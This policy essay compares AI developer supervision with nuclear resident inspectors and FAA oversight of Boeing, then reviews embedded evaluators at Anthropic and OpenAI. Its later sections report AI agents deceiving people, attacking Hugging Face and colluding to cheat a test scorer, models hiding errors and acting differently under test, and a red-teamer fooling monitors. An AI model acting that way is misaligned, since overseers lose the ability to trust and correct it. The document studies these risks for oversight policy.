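Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A pill seldom becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after making it, so it makes sense for regulators to approve the pill. But a bank's products can become unsafe overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

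Under the proposal, a developer would report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or add substantially to the risk of severe harm. It would have to do so whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

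Suppose a developer produces 34 checkpoints a week, or 442 in a quarter. If the law required a report on every "new" model, someone would have to decide 442 times whether the latest checkpoint was new. Under the alternative, the developer might file one quarterly report and three separate notices about a much larger training run, an always-on agent and wider access for its staff. An examiner could read the test records and choose ten checkpoints to retest. Bank examiners do much the same when they read a bank's lending rules and pull a sample of loan files, without approving each loan.

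One objection is that dangerous properties belong to particular models. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, two fine-tunes used the same insecure code, but only one produced a broadly misaligned model. A single company could have run both with the same staff, budget and procedures. OpenAI also released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite running its usual launch checks.

Sampling doesn't fully solve this. If one of the 442 checkpoints is harmful, a random sample of ten has about a 2% chance of including it. A fault may last longer when each checkpoint builds on the one before. If it persists through a week's 34 checkpoints, the chance of sampling at least one of them rises to about 55%. The examiner's test must still detect the fault.

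Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law should cover companies according to their size, and that it could still require tests of particular models. They also see two problems with a law that applies only once a model is dangerous. First, dangerous tendencies may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and developers would have a reason not to look for them. Second, a model's safety depends partly on the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, which an examination of the model alone would miss.

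This scheme handles the question of whom to regulate well, but it is weaker on what happens between reports, because the developer still has to recognise which decisions are major. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it probably would not have disclosed the update in advance under this scheme. Regular comparison with a fixed baseline could trigger notice even when no decision had seemed major, provided the developer had a test for the fault.

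A spending threshold also misses small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may eventually spread to developers well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

Existing laws and bills combine the two approaches. SB 53 applies to developers based on compute, but some of its duties, such as the safety framework, concern the company as a whole. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers depend on spending and revenue, which is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. ARI proposes permanent government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days. ARI expects the government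 to run short of capacity before expertise, and would let accredited private examiners do some of the work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how closely a regulator should watch a covered company. Their options range from only requiring developers to disclose what they are doing to having the government oversee them as it does nuclear plants, with operating licences, strict safety protocols and continuous inspection.

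## What resident inspectors do in nuclear plants and aircraft factories

In the early 1970s, American nuclear inspectors worked from regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and most of the rest preparing for visits and writing reports, so they had to rely heavily on the owners' records. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the plants and covered two sites each. In an early paper, NRC staff considered the trial a success, mainly because the inspectors could make better use of their time.

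The NRC formally adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors to plants the following year. The agency sped up the expansion after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Each plant now has at least two residents. The NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Until 2001, the NRC's policy was to assign each site one more inspector than it had reactors. The agency then cut sites with two reactors from three inspectors to two, saying plants had become safer. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that owners under pressure to cut costs needed more watching.

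### A resident's working day

A resident might begin in the control room, reading the operators' log and asking about anything unusual that happened overnight. Later the resident might watch a pump test, walk through a building looking for leaks, and read the reports in which the plant's staff record problems and plan repairs. Residents sometimes come in at night or on weekends. They make the agency's first assessment of any accident, and employees can bring them safety concerns.

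Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations gives resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, once they identify themselves and comply with the security and radiation rules. The plant's owner must give them an office. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

Prescribed inspections take up only part of this time. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put them at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, including inspections by visiting specialists. That is about one person's working year. Residents spend many of their other hours monitoring the state of the plant, preparing, writing reports and responding to events.

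### From a closed valve to a penalty

Suppose a resident inspector on a morning walk finds that a valve on an emergency cooling line is closed when it should be open. The inspector tells the control room, and operators reopen the valve within minutes. That fixes the safety problem, but most of the NRC's work on it is still to come.

The resident must first judge whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether the failure was more than minor. The company has to correct a minor failure, but the NRC normally leaves it out of the inspection report. Anything more serious becomes a "finding", which the agency rates green, white, yellow or red, from least to most significant. For the valve, the rating would depend largely on how much the fault had raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. Engineers would have to work out how long the valve had been closed and whether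 another line could have done the job.

A green finding goes into a public quarterly report, which the NRC aims to issue within 45 days of the end of the quarter. If the resident found the valve on the first day of the quarter, the public might read about it four and a half months later. A white or worse finding goes to a panel of managers and risk specialists, who agree on a preliminary rating and send it to the company in a letter. The company can contest the rating in writing or at a meeting. The NRC aims to settle the final rating within 90 days of that letter, which itself takes weeks or months to prepare. The agency then decides on extra inspections and penalties.

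Residents can decide on their own where to look, whom to question and which documents to read, but they can't fine the company or order it to shut down a reactor. They have to persuade the operators to act or call supervisors at the NRC, where senior officials can issue an order.

The operating licence sometimes makes an order unnecessary. For example, it requires the owner to shut down the reactor within 36 hours of finding a leak through the metal boundary that holds in the cooling water. A resident who points out such a leak doesn't need to persuade the owner that it is dangerous, because the NRC and the owner settled that when they wrote the licence.

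### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had two resident inspectors in 2000. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was about six inches thick. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained at the bottom of the hole. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

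The cause was boric acid, which plants like Davis-Besse dissolve in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had been corroding the steel for at least four years.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the signs that the NRC's inspectors knew about:

- The rate of unexplained leakage had been at most about 0.06 gallons a minute. It rose as high as 0.8 in 1998, mostly because of a faulty valve, and after FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
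- Acid deposits kept blocking the building's air coolers. Staff had seldom needed to clean them before 1998, but did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002, and the filters also collected fine particles of rust.
- In 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

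The resident did not recall the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time, because he did not know what rust and acid on the lid might mean. The other resident thought he might well have read the report and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, although its paperwork recorded the job as done.

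The NRC had the knowledge that the residents lacked, having written to plant owners about acid corrosion in 1988 and about cracked tubes in 1997. But the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the agency's letters on acid corrosion. The residents, in turn, knew about all the signs of leakage, but the agency's procedures didn't require them to pass on matters that seemed unimportant, and the news never reached a specialist who might have recognised the pattern. The branch chief responsible for the plant said he had not known about the acid in the coolers and filters.

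The official leakage limit was also falsely reassuring. Owners had to act if unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the crack beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. The measurement was so imprecise that the daily figure was sometimes negative. In 1993 the industry had concluded, and the NRC had agreed, that owners would probably notice a leaking tube before it seriously damaged the lid, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

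FirstEnergy's good reputation also made closer scrutiny less likely. The NRC rated Davis-Besse green throughout the two years before the discovery, so it received less attention than nearby plants with known problems. The NRC's regional office had unfilled posts, and a senior engineering job covering the plant was vacant for most of two long periods. GAO doubted that filling those posts would have been enough, because plants produce several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only a few.

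Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. Each sign had an innocent explanation, and the faulty valve did account for most of the leakage in 1998. Resident inspectors at other plants must have seen rust and leaks that came to nothing. But an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, according to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The task force blamed the NRC and the industry for not following up on events at other reactors, FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew.

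The discovery followed from large cracks found around the tubes at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, in spring 2001. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut its plant down by December, but the agency then compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such decisions, had underestimated the risk, and had allowed the delay even though its own risk estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted.

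The reactor shut down more than six months after the NRC's request, and nobody stationed at the plant could have shortened that delay by much. The agency later estimated that the lid could have held for another two to 13 months. The NRC did not give the case its worst rating, red, until May 2003, and it proposed a fine of $5.45 million only in April 2005, a year after FirstEnergy restarted the reactor.

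### Fewer hours of inspection

The NRC is cutting its prescribed inspection hours by 38% through a vote on March 25, 2026, and related changes, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That would leave about 1,250 hours a year at the typical site. Each plant keeps its two residents, who will take over some of the visiting teams' work. The residents lose five of their procedures, on subjects such as flood protection and plant modifications, but other procedures will absorb the most important parts. The agency will also write up fewer findings of very low significance.

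NRC staff justify the cut by the industry's record. Events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of that period. Those figures are fairly solid because they don't depend on how hard inspectors look. The staff also cite the few problems found by the five procedures, which is weaker evidence. In 2000 the NRC dropped its inspection of corrosion control programmes, which it had rarely carried out, and stopped including minor matters in its reports. The leakage at Davis-Besse then disappeared from those reports for two years. Plants have had to examine their reactor lids much more thoroughly since 2002, so that fault is unlikely to go unnoticed for so long again.

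The pandemic, which disrupted inspections in 2020, offers some evidence of what inspectors contribute. The NRC separates findings made by its inspectors from "self-revealed" ones, where a fault was noticed because it affected equipment or operations. Both kinds fell to a low that year and rose again afterwards, but the inspectors' findings fell and recovered much more sharply. This suggests that people on site catch faults that would otherwise stay hidden, though it isn't conclusive, because the NRC had also changed its guidance on what counted as minor. One NRC employee told Nilsen (2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*) that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

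In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

### FAA inspectors at Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the panel months earlier so a team could repair rivets. They closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody recorded the work. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause.

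An auditor reading Boeing's files would have found no entry for the door plug, and so no reason to ask about it. An inspector on the factory floor could have seen the open plug and asked who would sign for it, but only if they happened to pass at the right time.

That June, Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused on auditing paperwork. After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its main supplier, where they could watch the work and talk to mechanics. It also limited Boeing to producing 38 of the aircraft a month.

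The FAA has since relaxed the limit in steps. It allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after what CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* calls extensive reviews by safety inspectors. Boeing then tested its own system at 47 a month, and the FAA carried out a final "capstone review", which Boeing passed in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that by September Boeing was struggling to hold that rate because its wing production had fallen behind. A new production line north of Seattle still needed an FAA audit in November before it could deliver aircraft, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

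In July 2026 the FAA also restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates that each new 737 MAX and 787 needs before it can fly. The decision followed an eight-month review, which Walsh (2026) describes in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

It is hard to tell how much the inspectors improved Boeing's work. The best evidence is that the FAA, after watching the factory closely, decided Boeing could safely build more aircraft, but this is the agency's own judgement of a company it supervises. Boeing also replaced its senior leaders, changed its manufacturing processes, and built fewer than 38 of the aircraft a month for more than a year after the accident, and any of these changes may account for some of the improvement. A count of the faults that FAA inspectors found before Boeing did, like the one the NRC keeps for reactors, would help show the inspectors' effect.

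Penalties were slow here too. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who acted on the FAA's behalf, to approve an aircraft so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had judged that it didn't meet the standards.

### Bennett's case for continuous supervision

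The writer Michael Bennett thinks that people who want strict AI regulation put too much weight on where inspectors work, which he considers a practical matter. In his view, good supervisors need a legal right to almost any information the company has, the power to act on it, and a steady supply of it between formal reviews. They also need to work on one company long enough to understand its technology, its habits and the people who run it.

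Bennett thinks inspecting AI is more like inspecting banks than nuclear plants. A reactor has pumps and valves that somebody should inspect in person, but most of the evidence about an AI model is digital, so a supervisor could read it remotely, as bank examiners in some countries do. He makes an exception for close study of a model's weights, which he thinks should happen at the developer's offices because a copy that leaves the building is easier to steal.

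Such supervision is expensive, and Bennett accepts that it makes sense only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. He counts between three and six American developers at the frontier. The worst dangers may also come from models that developers use internally, which a review before release could easily miss. He concedes that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to a reactor's estimated chance of core damage. He sees this as a reason to give supervisors more discretion, since nobody can yet write precise enough rules.

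The Davis-Besse case largely supports him. The plant had two inspectors based on site, and one of them apparently saw photographs of the problem. They needed a metallurgist's advice more than better access, and they could have gotten it by telephone.

The door plug case is harder to reconcile with Bennett's view, because remote supervision works only if the company records what matters. AI developers' systems automatically log far more than a factory does, which supports his view. But people also decide things in conversation. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, some testers said the model felt slightly off. An outsider who talked with those testers in person might have taken their unease more seriously than one who later read the favourable test scores. Bennett himself notes that staff can always talk privately in person, and that supervisors rely on the company to sort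 through far more material than they can read.

He warns that supervisors who lack the power to delay or stop something may end up as well-informed spectators, and his point applies wherever they are based.

### Capture and rotation

Inspectors who spend years at a company may come to share its interests, a problem known as capture. Money can cause it, for instance when an inspector hopes for a well-paid job at the company, and so can friendliness. A resident who eats with the plant's engineers every day may find it awkward to accuse them of carelessness, and may start to see problems as they do.

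The NRC warned in an early paper on the programme that a lone resident could lose objectivity. It considered a second resident the best protection. It also chose experienced people, limited their tours of duty and had them talk often to their supervisors. Today residents may stay at one plant for at most seven years. They must disclose earlier relationships with its staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social events that plant employees attend.

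When inspectors rotate out, they take years of knowledge with them. A commissioner who voted for the 2026 changes wrote that residents best understand their own sites' weaknesses, NRC records show. An inspector who needs a year to learn a plant spends a seventh of a seven-year posting learning, but half of a two-year one. Many residents leave well before the limit. In 2002, the typical senior resident had about six years' experience in the job, three of them at the current site, according to NRC data.

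Peter Wills, whose work on AI supervision Bennett builds on, suggests moving supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. He also suggests having outsiders check their work and examining one subject across several companies at once. Davis-Besse supports the last idea. Years of attention to that one plant had made its rust and acid seem normal, and the NRC insisted on a proper inspection only after cracks appeared at a plant in another state.

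GAO's account of Davis-Besse describes inspectors who lacked knowledge and an agency that trusted a company with a good record. It gives no sign of capture in the usual sense, with anyone protecting a friend or hoping for a job, but the trust had much the same result as capture. The residents twice assumed that FirstEnergy would fix what it had found. A rule against socialising would not have changed that, but checking whether FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid might have.

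Rotating inspectors between sites also doesn't relieve pressure from above when their own agency doesn't want to hear bad news. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's owner.

### What presence shortens

Stationing an inspector on site almost necessarily shortens the time between inspections, but only for the things the inspector chooses to look at. Resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for years while the reactor's lid corroded, hidden under its insulation.

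Having resident inspectors hardly changes how long reviews take. Residents don't approve reactor designs or licence amendments, and the specialists who do still have to read the application. FAA inspectors who know a Boeing production line may need less time to judge whether it can go faster, but the FAA still carried out a separate review before each increase in the production rate.

How much a resident inspector shortens the response time depends on the fault. With the closed valve, the resident recognises the problem on sight and the operators agree to fix it, so the response takes minutes rather than the weeks that might have passed before the next visit. At Davis-Besse, almost two years passed between the photographs and the shutdown. An inspector on site had been shown the evidence, but nobody who saw it understood it. When the NRC later suspected cracked tubes, it spent months negotiating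 a shutdown date.

Resident inspectors therefore help most with faults that they can recognise themselves and that the company is willing to correct at once. If a fault needs a specialist, the inspector has to know when to call one. If the company disagrees with the inspector, the response has to wait for an official with the power to overrule the company, unless a limit in the licence already decides the issue.

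## What embedded evaluators can do at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR spent four weeks from February 16, 2026, examining how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI inside their own companies. No law required them to take part. By mid-October METR had six people with desks at Anthropic, and a month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators see far more than outsiders used to, but most are there for a specific task, and none has a resident inspector's legal right of access.

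### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text of the model's reasoning). The companies also shared private information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast development was going.

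METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, the researchers used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. One benchmark required agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and they could recreate programs that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

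METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, to test how much opportunity such a model would have to misbehave. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas current models have to do their hardest thinking in a chain of thought that a monitor can read. METR judged that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

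The report concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR published the report on May 19, 64 days after the assessment ended. By then Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, and the warning about the coming months was two months old. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports took about as long. METR published its opinion of one section of the February report on May 8, and of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so an outside opinion on one may appear shortly before the next.

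The exercise covered each company as a whole, unlike a test before release, and METR designed it to be repeatable at intervals. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, when it studied Anthropic's pace of development.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the first exercise. Until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says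 its need for good relations with the companies affected these choices.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR next went to OpenAI after an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a computer security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 29, 18 days after the attack began, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits.

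METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that the two sides had agreed in advance, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

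The repeat visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work. The investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had selected the data. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, they would have had no way of knowing what the other 1,000 or so transcripts contained.

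The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the company's planned repairs would help, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. That November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

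OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledges that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

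The report came out on August 26, a little over six weeks after the attack. In a proposal that The Decoder summarised, METR acknowledged that a full investigation that also traced the causes could take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Two pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was for developers to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would also do so. He promised "employee-like access", according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

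The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators, and publication was the hardest point. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Those secrets, such as how a company trained a model, can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. In a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

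METR published its own terms on October 14. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. At each developer, it proposed to study incidents in which models had misbehaved, whether agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Three levels at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

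Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (how a model's parts fit together) are off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

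METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories that the two have defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The six also work apart from their METR colleagues. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if METR's people at OpenAI discovered a new kind of fault, the team at Anthropic might have to wait for the published report to learn of it. Sharing such findings matters in nuclear regulation, where the NRC insisted on a proper inspection at Davis-Besse because of cracks at another company's plant.

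METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

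Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, before its agreement with METR. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic promised Accenture's specialists access "comparable to an employee's", so that they could observe models during training and talk to staff. In October, however, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access.

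### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16 and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Each organisation has a specific task and receives the access OpenAI considers necessary for it. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess:

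- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did plan it, its reasoning would be detectable.

Earlier findings give reasons to check each of these claims. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo and OpenAI have also found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A good test result therefore needs support from records of real use. The value of those records depends on the fourth claim, because a log with no signs of subversion is weak evidence if the monitors can't recognise subversion.

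METR has two jobs at OpenAI. The first is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The second job, which METR and OpenAI have agreed to only provisionally, is to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks on a similar test and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on October 22.

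Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the later stages of training. Goodfire, which specialises in working out what happens inside a model, will study models during training to help find and fix faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

The table compares the seven arrangements. A dash marks a detail that the published accounts leave out.

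| Evaluator | People | Duration | Checkpoints and training records | Staff and internal messages | Control over publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | No end date given | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, but architecture needs approval | Staff may share information as with a colleague, except on barred subjects | Anthropic can redact set categories but has no veto | None announced |
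| Accenture at Anthropic | – | Investment planned over five years | Employee-like access promised, details unsettled | Direct conversations promised | – | None announced |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | One chapter of a Risk Report | What the review needs | – | Anthropic must approve | None announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints and records | Approved staff only, no Slack | OpenAI can redact confidential material | None announced |
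| METR at OpenAI | – | One training run, then probably a test of monitoring | Samples from that run | No Slack | – | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | – | Alignment tests and what it needs to judge them | No Slack | – | None announced |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | The inner workings of models in training | No Slack | Goodfire will publish some findings | None announced |

The difference in publication rules could matter a great deal if, for example, an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. At Anthropic, METR could investigate and publish its account, and Anthropic could remove only details in the agreed categories. At OpenAI, Apollo could publish what it learned from the conversation only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm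 it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer might have misunderstood what happened. But it also gives the company advance notice of an awkward finding, and readers have to guess what the company refused to confirm.

### Continuous presence or a review on site

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a continuous presence. The team has general access, employees can bring it news as it happens, and it isn't limited to a list of claims, so it can pursue problems that neither side expected. Accenture's work might also become continuous if Anthropic gives Accenture's specialists the access it promised. Goodfire may follow training closely, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and is more like a specialist contractor than an inspector.

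Apollo, Transluce and METR's team at OpenAI are doing reviews on site. They have deep access, but only to chosen models, tests or training runs, so they could easily miss a fault elsewhere in the company. METR's work on the large reinforcement learning run is the closest to continuous observation because METR chooses what to look for, though only within that run. SecureBio is reviewing a document that Anthropic has already written.

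Apollo will publish one report on the incentives that training creates and another on tests, internal use and detection. It has not announced a start date or said how long the reports will take. The timeline below compares Apollo's engagement with OpenAI's average of 52 days between main releases in 2026. It assumes that OpenAI releases a model on the day Apollo starts, that the two stages are equally long, and that each report takes 64 days to appear, as the Frontier Risk Report did.

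| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apollo starts work |
| 52 | OpenAI releases a second model |
| 60 | Apollo finishes its first stage |
| 104 | OpenAI releases a third model |
| 120 | Apollo finishes its second stage |
| 124 | Apollo publishes its first report |
| 156 | OpenAI releases a fourth model |
| 184 | Apollo publishes its second report |

On these assumptions, OpenAI would release three more models before the public read the second report. If each interval between releases lasted about 69 days, as the one before GPT-6 Astra did, it would release two. Even if Apollo needed no time to write, two newer models would still come out by day 120 at the average pace.

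The findings could still be current when the report appeared, because a company may use the same monitoring system, or the same way of rewarding its models, for several releases. If Apollo found that training had rewarded concealment, that could apply to every model trained in that way. A finding that one model had behaved well in internal use would go out of date much sooner. OpenAI could also act on what Apollo told it privately long before the report appeared, but outsiders would have to trust the company to do so.

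### Disputes over access and independence

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She finds it hard to call people employees in any sense if they can discuss the company's work only with approved colleagues. She also thinks interviews with staff help evaluators find what they have overlooked.

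OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a complaint about a manager would then have an obvious reason to end the conversation. Nuclear resident inspectors, by contrast, can take safety concerns from any worker at the plant.

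OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can use a process to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information or demand redactions merely because a finding was unfavourable, but it may still withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property.

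Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good organisations and deserves credit for admitting them voluntarily. He also thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September, even if they satisfy the White House Accord. On the published terms, he is right about Altman's promise, because evaluators, unlike ordinary employees, need permission to have a serious conversation with a colleague.

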